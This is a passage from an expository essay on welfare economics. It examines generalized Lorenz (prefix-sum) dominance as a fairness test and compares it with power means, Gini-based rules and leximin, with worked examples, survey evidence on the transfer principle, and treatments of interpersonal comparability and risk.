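| Outcome | p = 1 | p = 1/2 | p = 0 | p = −1 | Minimum |
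|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (2, 6, 10) | 6 | 5.48 | 4.93 | 3.91 | 2 |
| (1, 2, 20) | 7.67 | 5.27 | 3.42 | 1.94 | 1 |

Engineers call the same family alpha fairness, with α = 1 − p. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, find it unclear how to interpret α in practice. One interpretation is that a small gain to a person with half the utility of another counts 2^α times as much as the same gain to the other person.

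Power means with p ≤ 0 need positive utilities. *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* points out that Nash welfare, the product of utilities, loses its meaning when utilities can be negative. For two people, the product is 9 at (−3, −3) but only 1 at (1, 1), although both people are better off at (1, 1).

Generalized Gini functions avoid this problem. They weight people by rank, with larger weights for the worse off:

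G_w(u) = w1·u_(1) + ... + wn·u_(n), where w1 ≥ w2 ≥ ... ≥ wn ≥ 0

and u_(i) is the ith smallest utility. Since u_(i) = P_i(u) − P_{i−1}(u), with P_0 = 0, the same function is a combination of prefix sums:

G_w(u) = (w1 − w2)·P_1(u) + ... + (w_{n−1} − wn)·P_{n−1}(u) + wn·P_n(u).

No coefficient is negative, so G_w can fall only if some prefix sum falls. Each P_k is itself a generalized Gini function, with weight 1 on the k worst-off people and 0 on everyone else. Planners who all use generalized Gini functions but disagree about the weights therefore agree on exactly the pairs that dominance ranks.

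The family takes its name from the Gini coefficient, which is half the average difference between two people's utilities, divided by the average utility. With the weights (2(n − i) + 1)/n², the score equals the average utility multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. For three people, the weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. The outcome (2, 6, 10) has an average of 6, a Gini coefficient of 0.30 and a score of 4.22.

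Chen and Hooker also describe a rule that sums utilities until inequality becomes too great, counting each person's utility only up to a margin Δ above the lowest, which gives Σ min(u_i, u_min + Δ). This function is symmetric, monotone and concave, so it agrees with dominance too.

### Leximin

Leximin compares the worst-off people first and turns to the next worst-off only if they tie. It also agrees with dominance. Suppose x dominates y, and let k be the first position where their sorted lists differ. The entries before k are the same, so P_k(x) ≥ P_k(y) means x has the larger kth entry, and leximin ranks x higher.

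No continuous welfare function represents the leximin ranking. For every positive whole number m, leximin ranks (1 + 1/m, 1 + 1/m) above (1, 5), because the worst-off person has more. As m grows, the equal outcome approaches (1, 1), so a continuous function representing leximin would have to give (1, 1) at least as high a value as (1, 5), even though leximin ranks (1, 1) lower.

Even a discontinuous function cannot represent leximin. For every real number a, leximin prefers (a, a + 1) to (a, a), so the function would have to give (a, a + 1) a higher value. The intervals between these two values would not overlap for different a, so each would contain a different rational number. That is impossible because there are more real numbers than rational numbers.

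Leximin can still be used to choose an outcome. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2011), in *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, note that maximization does not require a continuous ranking. Applying several continuous rankings one after another, as leximin does, is enough. For any finite list of outcomes with positive utilities, a power mean with a low enough p ranks them exactly as leximin does.

### Rules that can contradict dominance

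Each rule below prefers an outcome to another that dominates it. G stands for the Gini coefficient.

| Rule | Preferred outcome | Dominating outcome | Property that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people above 3 | (1, 1, 4) | (2, 2, 2) | Concavity |
| Power mean with p = 2 | (2, 10) | (6, 6) | Concavity |
| 2u1 + u2 | (10, 2) | (6, 6) | Symmetry |
| Lowest Gini coefficient | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 100) | Monotonicity |
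| Average × (1 − G)/(1 + G) | (3500, 4000, 4500) | (3500, 4000, 4600) | Monotonicity |

Counting people above a threshold ignores how far below it the others are. A planner who cares about the threshold can instead add up the shortfalls. With a threshold of 3, they total 4 for (1, 1, 4) and 3 for (2, 2, 2), and minimizing the total agrees with dominance. Counting seems more reasonable if anything below 3 is useless, like an incomplete course of medicine. But then 1 and 2 are amounts of medicine, and the people who receive them should both have utility 0.

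The last rule in the table comes from work by Chipman and Dagum on welfare indices. Amiel and Cowell (1997), in *Inequality, Welfare and Monotonicity*, use the incomes shown to show its flaw. The index drops from 3,579 to 3,572 even though the richest person gains 100 and nobody loses. Multiplying the average by 1 − G instead gives an increase, from 3,778 to 3,789.

Chen and Hooker check a long list of rules against the transfer principle, which they call the Pigou–Dalton condition. The Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation satisfy it but can still disagree with dominance, because both can worsen when one person gains and nobody loses. The McLoone index, which compares the total of the lower half with what those people would have at the median, violates the condition. Moving 1 unit from the best-off person to the middle one turns (2, 6, 10) into (2, 7, 9), which raises the median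 and makes the worst-off person appear further behind.

### Symmetry, desert and prior claims

The usual case for symmetry assumes that people differ only in what is being compared. *Measuring Inequality Without the Pigou–Dalton Condition* (Chateauneuf and Moyes, 2005) makes this assumption explicitly for incomes. In practice, one person may have worked harder or received a promise, and another may be owed compensation.

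In 1930, the philosopher W. D. Ross asked readers to imagine two worlds with equal amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In the first, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, and in the second the reverse is true. Ross expected people to prefer the first. If the two groups are the same size, the worlds can contain exactly the same utilities, assigned to different people, and under symmetry they are then equally good.

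Prior claims raise a similar problem. The outcome (7, 6) dominates (2, 10), but the second person loses 4 units in the move from (2, 10) to (7, 6). If that person gained the advantage through fair exchange, someone who accepts Robert Nozick's entitlement theory will object that the numbers don't show how people came to have what they have.

A defender can reply that symmetry only rules out favoring people for being who they are. Anyone who thinks that claims matter can build them into the numbers before making the comparison. Weighted majorization, which mathematicians also call d-majorization, does this by giving each person a positive claim d_i and comparing utility per unit of claim:

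1. Sort people by u_i/d_i, from lowest to highest.
2. Plot their cumulative utility against their cumulative claim, and join the points with straight lines.
3. Rank x at least as high as y if its curve is nowhere below the curve of y.

If the totals are also equal, y d-majorizes x. With equal claims, the curve is the generalized Lorenz curve up to scale, and the test is ordinary dominance. With unequal claims, passing the test is equivalent to Σ d_i·g(x_i/d_i) ≥ Σ d_i·g(y_i/d_i) for every concave g that never decreases. When the totals are equal, the test is also equivalent to x = Ay for some nonnegative matrix A whose columns each sum to 1 and which satisfies Ad = d. If all claims are equal, Ad = d means the rows also sum to 1, so A is doubly stochastic.

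Suppose two people have claims of 1 and 3, and compare (6, 6) with (3, 9), which both total 12. In (6, 6) they get 6 and 2 per unit of claim, so the 3 units that receive the least get 6 in total. In (3, 9) both people get 3 per unit, so any 3 units get 9. Relative to these claims, (3, 9) is the fairer outcome, although (6, 6) dominates it in the ordinary sense.

This repair needs someone to supply the claims, and it assumes that they should ideally be met in proportion. Meeting claims in proportion can produce a dominated division. For example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule from bargaining theory gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could have gained. If two people divide 8 units and one of them can use at most 4, the most they could gain is 4 and 8. The rule gives each person two-thirds of their maximum, or (2.67, 5.33), although (4, 4) is feasible and dominates it. Chen and Hooker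 observe that the rule tends to favor people with greater opportunity.

Even someone who accepts 4 and 8 as legitimate claims might think that both people should fall short by the same amount, which gives (2, 6). They would then compare the differences u_i − d_i instead of the ratios. Weighted majorization therefore handles unequal claims only after people have agreed on how large the claims are and what it means to meet them fairly.

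### Monotonicity and levelling down

Dominance is a test of welfare that gives weight to equality, and it can favor the less equal of two outcomes. For example, (1, 1, 100) dominates (1, 1, 1) because its prefix sums are 1, 2 and 102 instead of 1, 2 and 3, even though the gap between the best-off and worst-off is 99 instead of 0. Chen and Hooker recommend a pure equality measure only when an equal distribution is the main goal, regardless of efficiency or other forms of fairness.

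The main argument for accepting this ranking is the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism, which Derek Parfit made prominent in the 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* If equality is good in itself, reducing (1, 1, 100) to (1, 1, 1) must be an improvement in at least one respect. But nobody gains and one person loses 99 units, so critics deny that it is better in any respect. Larry Temkin replied that the objection assumes an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and that this assumption would also rule out other ideals many people accept, such as giving people what they deserve.

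Most egalitarians value other things besides equality, and many of them can accept monotonicity. Consider the welfare function

W(u) = average − c × D,

where D is half the average difference between two people, or equivalently the average multiplied by the Gini coefficient. The constant c measures how much equality matters. This function gives the best-off person a weight of 1/n − c(n − 1)/n², which is nonnegative as long as c ≤ n/(n − 1). With c = 1 it is the average multiplied by 1 − G, and it rates (1, 1, 100) at 12 and (1, 1, 1) at 1. With c = 2 it rates them at −10 and 1, and so recommends levelling down. Monotonicity excludes only egalitarians who would let equality outweigh a gain that costs nobody anything.

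Prioritarians avoid the objection differently, by holding that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how other people are doing. A sum of g(u_i) with an increasing, strictly concave g represents this view. Both this sum and the egalitarian function with c = 1 agree with dominance, so planners can apply the criterion without choosing between the two positions.

The difference matters for pairs that dominance does not rank. Suppose two people can have either (4, 9) or (5, 7), while a third person's utility stays the same. The three-person Gini weights are proportional to 5, 3 and 1. If the third person has 0, the weighted scores are 21 and 22, so the Gini rule favors (5, 7). If the third person has 20, the scores are 67 and 66, so it favors (4, 9). A prioritarian who adds up separate contributions would make the same choice in both cases, because the third person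 contributes the same amount to either option.

Amiel and Cowell acknowledge that not everyone accepts monotonicity as a principle of welfare. The doubts are stronger for incomes than for utilities. One person's wealth can harm others by lowering their status or giving that person power over them. But if (1, 1, 100) is a list of utilities, the two 1s already include the effects of any such harms.

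### Do people accept the transfer principle?

Concavity matters to the criterion because, together with symmetry, it implies that a progressive transfer never makes an outcome worse. In *Measurement of Income Inequality* (1992), the economists Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell tested whether people share this judgment by giving a questionnaire to 1,108 students in the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany. In one question, they asked which of two income distributions was more unequal, (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) or (1, 5, 6, 10, 13). Moving 1 unit from the person with 7 to the person with 4 turns the first distribution into the second.

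Only 35 percent of the students said inequality was lower after the transfer, while 42 percent said it was higher and 22 percent saw no difference. When another question described such a transfer in words, 60 percent agreed that it reduced inequality. Jancewicz, in *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined*, repeated the questionnaire with 132 Polish students and found similar figures of 38 and 55 percent. The principle had support in both forms from 23 percent, about the share expected if the two answers were unrelated.

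Jancewicz also interviewed ten of these students. Most had not noticed that the numbers represented a transfer. Those who rejected it often liked the even steps in (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) and objected that the change left the poorest person further from the others. When they read the principle in words, they tended to picture a rich person giving to a poor one.

Later questionnaires varied the donor and the recipient. Amiel and Cowell (2000), in *Attitudes towards risk and inequality*, reported that people were less likely to reject the principle when transfers involved the extremes of the distribution. Aymeric and Magdalou (2024), in *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?*, collected the results of that study and four others that used the same questions. All five surveyed students, who compared (2, 5, 9, 20, 30) with the result of a small transfer:

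| Transfer of 1 unit | Agreement among 587 students in seven countries | Range across the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Richest to poorest | 74% | 54–80% |
| Richest to second-poorest | 61% | 47–71% |
| Second-richest to second-poorest | 48% | 40–58% |
| Middle to second-poorest | 40% | 33–58% |

Across the studies, only 10 to 26 percent of students gave the answer the principle requires on every question. One study asked five questions and the others asked six. The lowest figure came from *Why Do People Violate the Transfer Principle?* (Amiel, Cowell and Slottje, 2004), which surveyed students at 17 American universities.

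### Narrower kinds of transfer

Chateauneuf and Moyes argue that these respondents may have a coherent view of inequality. A progressive transfer brings two people closer together, but it can widen the gaps between them and other people. When (1, 3, 5, 7) becomes (1, 3, 6, 6), the two richest become equal, but the person who rises from 5 to 6 moves further ahead of the two poorest.

They propose three stricter tests for distributions with equal totals. One requires that no gap between any two ranks grows. Another looks at deprivation, which is the sum of a person's gaps to everyone richer, and requires that it not rise at any rank. The remaining test does the same for satisfaction, the sum of a person's gaps to everyone poorer. Passing any of these tests implies dominance, but dominance implies none of them. Four transfers starting from (1, 3, 5, 7) show the difference:

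| Result | Transfer | No gap grows | No deprivation grows | No satisfaction grows | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 5, 6) | Richest to poorest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (1, 3, 6, 6) | Richest to second-richest | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| (2, 2, 5, 7) | Second-poorest to poorest | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| (1, 4, 4, 7) | Second-richest to second-poorest | No | No | No | Yes |

Each test has its own basic transfer, and every improvement that the test recognizes can be produced by a sequence of these transfers. For the test on gaps, if someone gives, everyone richer must give the same amount, and if someone receives, everyone poorer must receive the same amount. The deprivation test requires this solidarity only of donors, and the satisfaction test only of recipients.

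Aymeric and Magdalou tested these ideas in January 2021 on 1,028 people chosen to represent the French population. Each respondent judged 40 transfers of a single unit among five people. Four further questions checked their understanding by asking them to compare an unequal distribution with complete equality. Only 448 respondents answered all four correctly, and their judgments of the transfers were as follows:

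| Transfer | Inequality fell | No difference | Inequality rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest to poorest | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| Someone else to poorest | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| Richest to someone else | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| Neither richest nor poorest involved | 39% | 42% | 18% |

In the full sample, 38 percent of answers were that inequality fell, 42 percent that there was no difference and 20 percent that it rose. This is weak support for the claim that every progressive transfer reduces inequality. Dominance requires only that such a transfer never makes things worse, and "no difference" is compatible with that. Even for transfers among people in the middle, only 18 percent of the answers from the 448 contradict it. This figure may understate the disagreement, because Jancewicz's interviewees admitted sometimes choosing "the same" when they were unsure.

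Aymeric and Magdalou also estimated the rank weights that best fit each person's answers. They used a one-parameter family of weights in which the value 2 gives the average multiplied by 1 − G. The median estimate was 2.04 or 2.23, depending on the fitting method. Individuals were much less consistent with the theory than this median suggests. When the researchers estimated the weights point by point, only 10 to 36 percent of respondents had weights that satisfied the full transfer principle, while about 76 percent had weights that satisfied the version with solidarity on both sides.

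These surveys asked about income inequality, whereas dominance here concerns welfare and compares utilities. Someone can believe that moving from (1, 3, 5, 7) to (1, 4, 4, 7) increases inequality and still think it improves the outcome. If the poorest person resents being left behind, that resentment should already have lowered their utility.

Restricting the requirement to the narrower transfers makes no difference for a planner who adds up separate contributions g(u_i). Chateauneuf and Moyes prove that g must be concave even if the planner is only required to accept changes in which no gap grows. Take any utilities a < b with midpoint m, and replace (a, m, ..., m, b) with (m, m, ..., m, m). No gap grows, so the planner must rate the new outcome at least as high, which means 2g(m) ≥ g(a) + g(b). A continuous g that satisfies this for every a and b is concave, so the sum never falls after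 a progressive transfer.

Rank-based rules can be consistent with the narrower view. With weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, from poorest to richest, (1, 3, 5, 7) scores 3.6. The transfer from richest to poorest raises the score to 3.8, while the one that produces (1, 4, 4, 7) lowers it to 3.4. Chen and Hooker found that a rule from the optimization literature also passes the test with solidarity on both sides but fails the ordinary transfer principle. That rule gives priority to the worst-off until the loss in total utility becomes too high.

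Such weights are hard to defend as a measure of welfare. They rule out the transfer in the middle only if a unit counts for less when it goes to the second-poorest person than when it goes to the second-richest. A supporter has to argue that helping the second-poorest person wrongs the poorest by leaving them further behind, even if the poorest person's utility stays the same.

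## What must be known about people's utilities before the comparison means anything?

To compute prefix sums, we sort the utilities and then add them. Sorting assumes that we can compare levels, meaning that we can tell whether Ann is better or worse off than Bob. Adding assumes that we can compare differences, meaning that we can tell whether Ann's gain is larger than Bob's loss. Comparing outcomes by P_1 requires only level comparisons, and comparing them by P_n requires only difference comparisons. The sums in between require both, because we have to find the k worst-off people before we can total their utilities.

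### Changes of scale

Utility has no natural unit or zero, so a ranking should not depend on which ones we choose. Suppose we replace every utility u with a + bu, where b is positive and everyone has the same a and b. Each prefix sum P_k becomes ka + b·P_k in both outcomes, so the larger sum stays larger and dominance still holds. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call this cardinal full comparability. The unit and zero are arbitrary but shared, so we can compare both levels and differences in utility across people.

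Other changes of scale can alter the ranking. The outcome (3, 3) dominates (2, 4), because its prefix sums are 3 and 6 instead of 2 and 6. Here is what happens to this pair under five rescalings:

| Rescaling | (3, 3) becomes | (2, 4) becomes | Dominant outcome | Larger sum | Leximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double everything and add 10 | (16, 16) | (14, 18) | (3, 3) | Tie | (3, 3) |
| Add 3 to the first person only | (6, 3) | (5, 4) | (2, 4) | Tie | (2, 4) |
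| Double the second person only | (3, 6) | (2, 8) | Neither | (2, 4) | (3, 3) |
| Square everything | (9, 9) | (4, 16) | Neither | (2, 4) | (3, 3) |
| Take square roots | (1.73, 1.73) | (1.41, 2) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |

Adding 3 to one person's utilities reverses the fairness ranking of the two outcomes. We therefore cannot say which outcome is fairer unless we know where Ann's zero lies relative to Bob's.

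Squaring applies the same transformation to everyone's utility and keeps people in the same order, but the ranking of the two vectors still no longer holds. Squaring stretches differences between high utilities more than differences between low ones, so the second person's gain from 3 to 4 becomes 7 units, while the first person's loss from 3 to 2 becomes 5.

Applying the same increasing concave function, such as the square root, to everyone's utilities preserves every dominance ranking. If φ and g are both increasing and concave, then g(φ(u)) is also an increasing concave function of u, so dominance on the original scale already covers a planner who adds up g of the rescaled utilities. This gives some protection against measurement error. If the true scale is an increasing concave function of the measured one, and the function is the same for everyone, every verdict on the measured scale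 is correct. The true scale may also rank more pairs. For example, neither (9, 9) nor (4, 16) dominates the other, but after taking square roots, (3, 3) dominates (2, 4).

If we know only who is better off than whom, any increasing function may be the right rescaling. Concavity then adds nothing, and we can rank outcomes only by comparing their sorted lists entry by entry. This comparison does not rank (5, 6, 8) above (2, 6, 10), because its largest entry is smaller. An increasing function that is close to 0 for utilities up to 8 and close to 1 at 10 turns these outcomes into roughly (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

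### What the sum and leximin need

The sum and leximin each need only half of this information. In the table, adding 3 to one person's utilities leaves the sums tied, and squaring every utility leaves the leximin choice unchanged.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that this difference in information nearly determines the two rules. They consider complete rankings that satisfy three conditions:

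- The ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities in those two options.
- An option is better if someone gains and nobody loses.
- It doesn't matter who has which utility.

If the ranking must also stay the same when each person's zero moves separately, only ranking by the sum of utilities remains. If it must instead stay the same whenever everyone's utilities undergo the same increasing rescaling, and must not depend on people whom the choice doesn't affect, only leximin and leximax remain. Leximax gives priority to the best-off person, and a mild equity condition excludes it.

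Many functions between these two extremes need more information than dominance does. The product of utilities favors (3, 3) over (1, 7), by 9 to 7. If we add 10 to every utility, it favors (11, 17) over (13, 13), by 187 to 169. A planner who uses the product therefore needs a meaningful zero, as do planners who use most other power means. Dominance ranks neither pair, so there is no ranking to reverse. More generally, changing the unit or zero turns each increasing concave g into another increasing concave g, so individual planners' rankings may change, but the rankings they all agree on stay the same. Dominance also needs a meaningful zero once we ask whether an outcome achieves, say, half of the best possible prefix sum.

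Blackorby and Bossert report a theorem by Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers that sharpens the contrast. It applies to complete rankings for societies of at least three people that require only that people's utilities share a common unit and zero. If such a ranking is symmetric, counts every gain that harms no one as an improvement, ignores unaffected people and does not always favor inequality, it must either be leximin or agree with the sum whenever the totals differ. A complete compromise between the two must therefore give up one of these conditions or use more information, whereas dominance avoids the choice by leaving some pairs unranked.

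Without comparisons between people, almost no ranking of utility vectors is possible. Choices between gambles can reveal how large one of Ann's gains is relative to her other gains, but Ann's and Bob's scales each have their own unit and zero. When there are only two options, each person has two utility numbers, and changing the unit and zero can turn them into any other two numbers in the same order, so the only information left is which option each person prefers. Blackorby and Bossert show that a continuous ranking that respects unanimous preferences must then match one person's preferences in every case, which is a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Hammond (1976), in *Why ethical measures of inequality need interpersonal comparisons*, concludes that no ethical measure of inequality can exist without such comparisons.

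Sen (1976) expects people to agree much more readily about who is better off than about any particular set of numbers, which is an argument for relying on levels alone. But *Interpersonal level comparability implies comparability of utility differences* argues that, under very general conditions, anyone who can compare levels can also compare differences. Suppose, for illustration, that the relative sizes of each person's own gains are meaningful. Two matches between Ann's levels and Bob's then fix the conversion between their scales, just as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the conversion between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If Ann at 0 is as well off as Bob at 20, and Ann at 10 is as well off as Bob at 40, a gain of 1 on Ann's scale equals a gain of 2 on Bob's. d'Aspremont and Gevers also doubt that leximin saves much effort in practice, because they think that once we allow comparisons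 between people at all, the difference in how hard the information is to get is illusory.

### Resources are not utilities

Often we can observe what people receive but not how much good it does them. Suppose two people share 10 units of a resource. The first gains 1 unit of utility from each unit of the resource, and the second gains 4. Measured in resources, the equal split (5, 5) dominates every other way of dividing the 10 units. Measured in utilities, it doesn't:

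| Resources | Utilities | P_1 | P_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | (5, 20) | 5 | 25 |
| (8, 2) | (8, 8) | 8 | 16 |
| (0, 10) | (0, 40) | 0 | 40 |

None of these utility vectors dominates another. No other split dominates all the rest either, because only the split (8, 2) gives the largest minimum utility and only (0, 10) gives the largest total. If both people gained 4 per unit, converting resources to utilities would multiply both people's amounts by the same factor, and the equal split would still dominate.

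The planner in this example knows who benefits more. Suppose instead that the planner knows the two rates but thinks either person is equally likely to have the higher one. The equal split gives utilities of 5 and 20 either way, while (8, 2) gives either (8, 8) or (32, 2). Since (5, 20) is the midpoint of (8, 8) and (2, 32), equal division gives at least as much expected welfare under every symmetric concave welfare function. The argument goes back to Abba Lerner, and Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies*, point out that the argument extends Atkinson's theorem to people with different utility functions.

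Dominance in income does carry over to utility when everyone has the same increasing, concave utility function v, for the reason given above for common concave rescalings. For example, the incomes (3, 3) dominate (2, 4), so the utilities (v(3), v(3)) dominate (v(2), v(4)) for any such v. Trannoy and Weymark describe such a population as homogeneous. The planner does not need to know v, which is why economists could apply the test to income data without measuring anyone's well-being.

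Both assumptions are questionable. Le Breton calls it "very demanding" to treat individuals as identical. Concavity can fail when small amounts are useless. If the only thing worth buying is a train ticket that costs 4, incomes of (3, 3) buy no journeys and incomes of (2, 4) buy one. Even when both assumptions hold, the inference from incomes to utilities cannot be reversed. If v is the square root, incomes of (9, 9) and (4, 16) give utilities of (3, 3) and (2, 4). The first utility vector dominates the second, but the income vectors are unranked.

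### A fair allocation with no fair utilities

In the example with 10 units, the equal split is still a decent compromise. Its prefix sums are 5 and 25, and the largest feasible values, 8 and 40, are each 1.6 times as large. *Fair Multi-agent Persuasion with Submodular Constraints* gives a construction in which the shortfall grows with the number of people.

Suppose 2n people are in n pairs, and a lottery selects one pair. Each person's allocation is the probability that their pair wins. If every pair has a probability of 1/n, everyone's allocation is 1/n. This dominates every other allocation, because the allocations always sum to 2 and no division of 2 is more equal. Mathematicians call such an outcome least-majorized.

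A person's utility is their allocation multiplied by a fixed personal value. In pair i, one member's value is n^(2i) and the other's is N − n^(2i), where N is the same huge number for all pairs. With ten pairs and n = 10, for example, the lower values are 100, 100², and so on up to 100¹⁰, and N can be 10²⁴.

Any one prefix sum P_i can be made large by giving pair i a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine pairs 0.01. The lower-valued member of pair i then has a utility of 0.91 × 100^i. The only people with less are the lower-valued members of the i − 1 earlier pairs, so P_i is at least 0.91 × 100^i.

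But no lottery can do this for all ten sums at once. The probabilities add up to 1, so some pair i has a probability of at most 0.1. Among the lower-valued members of pairs 1 to i, the one in pair i has at most 0.1 × 100^i, and the others have at most 100^(i−1) in total, which is 0.01 × 100^i. P_i cannot exceed the total of any i people, so it is at most 0.11 × 100^i. It therefore falls short of what was feasible by a factor of at least 0.91/0.11, or about 8.3.

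For n pairs, the same calculation gives a factor greater than n − 2. One allocation dominates all the others, but no utility vector does so even approximately, to within a factor that grows more slowly than the number of people. The probabilities in this example are perfectly fair, and the problem is entirely due to how differently people value winning.

### Differing needs and several goods

Differences in need cause the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose Ann has an income of 12 and medical costs of 6, while Bob has an income of 10 and no such costs. Moving 1 unit from Ann to Bob equalizes their incomes at 11, but makes what they have left after medical costs less equal, changing it from (6, 10) to (5, 11). Le Breton mentions family size, age and health as characteristics that matter in this way. A planner then has to compare joint distributions of income and need, as Atkinson and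 François Bourguignon did in 1983, or convert incomes into utilities first.

With several goods, distributing each one more equally can leave people less equal overall. Suppose Ann has 4 loaves of bread and Bob has 4 bowls of rice, and each loaf or bowl makes one meal. If Ann gives Bob half of her bread, the bread is split equally and the rice is unchanged, but Ann now has 2 meals and Bob has 6, instead of 4 each. Kolm showed in 1977 that a redistribution is certain to be an improvement for every concave utility function people might share only if the same doubly stochastic matrix smooths all the goods. Here, Bob would also have to give Ann half of his rice. This condition rarely holds. Atkinson and Bourguignon obtained less restrictive tests in 1982 by limiting how the goods can interact in people's utility functions, but Le Breton finds the resulting class of functions hard to interpret.

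Another approach is to use market prices to reduce each person's bundle of goods to a single amount of money. Foster and colleagues show why this requires care with an example in which three people trade two goods and share one concave utility function. The richest gives a little of both goods to one poorer person and much more to the other. This changes demand, and the price of the first good rises by a sixth relative to the second. The person who received the small gift buys only the first good and can now afford less of it than before. The three utilities go from about (600, 600, 610) to about (593, 601, 608). Both poorer people have a larger share of income, but the original utilities dominate the new ones.

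Using the same prices for both allocations solves the problem. Suppose that everyone has the same strictly concave utility function and that, under allocation x, everyone buys the best bundle they can afford at current prices. Foster and colleagues prove that if people's spending under x dominates the cost of their bundles under y at the same prices, then the utilities under x dominate those under y. Dominance in spending means that each person under x could have afforded a certain average of the bundles under y. The bundle they chose is at least as good as this average bundle, and by concavity the average bundle's utility is at least the average of the utilities of the bundles under y. The weights in these averages form a doubly stochastic matrix, so the utilities under x dominate those under y.

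### Before and after a coin toss

When chance affects the outcome, we can apply the test to people's expected utilities before the uncertainty resolves or to their realized utilities afterwards. Economists call these the ex-ante and ex-post views. Here are five options for two people, where the coin is fair:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
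| Slightly unequal split | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Coin toss | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |
| Fixed winner | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Shared risk | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (½, ½) |

Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people gets utility 1 and which gets 0. Before the toss, this is as good as an equal split, because each person expects ½ either way. Once the coin lands, the equal split dominates the outcome whichever side comes up, since its prefix sums, starting with the worse-off person, are ½ and 1 instead of 0 and 1.

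The two views can also contradict each other. Before the toss, the coin toss dominates the slightly unequal split, because (½, ½) dominates (0.4, 0.6). After the toss, the slightly unequal split dominates the coin toss whichever way the coin lands. The conflict arises because prefix sums are concave, so P_k of the expected utilities is at least as large as the expected value of P_k. The two are always equal only for the total.

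In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used this property of the total to argue for utilitarianism. He assumed that society should maximize the expected value of some welfare function W and that its ranking should respect people's expected utilities. W must then be a weighted sum of utilities, up to a constant. For example, both people have the same expected utility under the coin toss as under the equal split, so the planner must be indifferent between the two, which means ½W(1, 0) + ½W(0, 1) = W(½, ½). If W is also symmetric, then W(1, 0) = W(½, ½), so W can't rank the equal split above the unequal one.

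Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the sum of utilities is the same whether a coin toss picks the winner or the winner is fixed. One person ends up with 1 and the other with 0 in both cases, but the coin toss gives both a fair chance. Diamond concluded that society should not maximize expected welfare. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, notes that the objection applies to more than utilitarianism. Any planner who applies a symmetric function to the realized utilities is also indifferent between the two, however much that function favors equality.

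John Broome replies to Diamond by putting the fairness into the utilities. If having had a chance matters to the loser, then losing a fair lottery is better for them than never having been considered, and the realized outcome is not really (1, 0). Fleurbaey accepts this as a way of preserving the framework but would prefer an explicit account of how much a fair chance is worth. Broome's reply shows that the realized test assumes the utilities already include everything relevant about how the outcome came about.

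Someone who wants to keep a preference for equality must give up one of Harsanyi's assumptions, and Fleurbaey describes the drawbacks of each choice. A planner who looks only at expected utilities may approve a change that is certain to make things worse. Fleurbaey's example is a changing climate that will harm either low or high latitudes. If nobody knows which, everyone's expected utility might not fall, even though either result would be much more unequal than the present.

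A planner who maximizes the expected sum of g over realized utilities avoids this but can overrule people for no good reason. Suppose the alternative to the shared risk is a guaranteed utility of 0.4 for each person. Both people prefer the risk, and neither option creates inequality. But if g is the square root, the planner chooses the guaranteed option, which scores 1.26 against 1 for the shared risk.

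Fleurbaey solves this by converting each realized outcome into the equal utility level that the planner considers just as good, then averaging those levels. With square roots, this level is 1 for (1, 1), 0 for (0, 0) and ¼ for (1, 0). The shared risk now scores ½ and beats the certain 0.4. The coin toss scores ¼, below the equal split, and still ties with the fixed winner. The drawback is that the ranking can depend on people whom the choice doesn't affect, including past generations.

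Others combine the two views. Gilboa, Ben-Porath and Schmeidler, in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, argue that inequality and uncertainty must be treated together. One such method evaluates both the expected and the realized utilities with a Gini function and averages the results. With equal weight on the two views, the equal split scores ½, the coin toss ⅜ and the fixed winner ¼, which is the order Diamond's intuition suggests. Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities*, show that for incomes, a continuous ranking that meets a few conditions must lie strictly between the two pure views whenever these differ. Fleurbaey objects that such combinations inherit the drawbacks of both.

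All of this assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that respect for people's preferences before the event is compatible with expected social welfare after it when the probabilities are given, but not when people form their own. Suppose Ann is 90 percent sure of heads and Bob is 90 percent sure of tails. Each expects a utility of 0.9 from the coin toss, so their expected utilities add up to 1.8, although their actual utilities can never add up to more than 1. In this case, even comparing sums gives different answers before and after the toss.

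If everyone agrees on the probabilities, someone who accepts Harsanyi's argument and cares only about the sum of utilities can still accept every dominance verdict, because a dominating outcome never has a lower total and the expected total equals the total of the expected utilities. They will agree that the equal split is at least as good as the coin toss but deny that it is better. The test is more informative for them when it compares incomes, because Pigou's argument for transfers then applies. With square-root utilities, for example, moving from incomes of (2, 4) to (3, 3) raises the sum of utilities from 3.41 to 3.46.

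## What can be said when neither outcome dominates the other?

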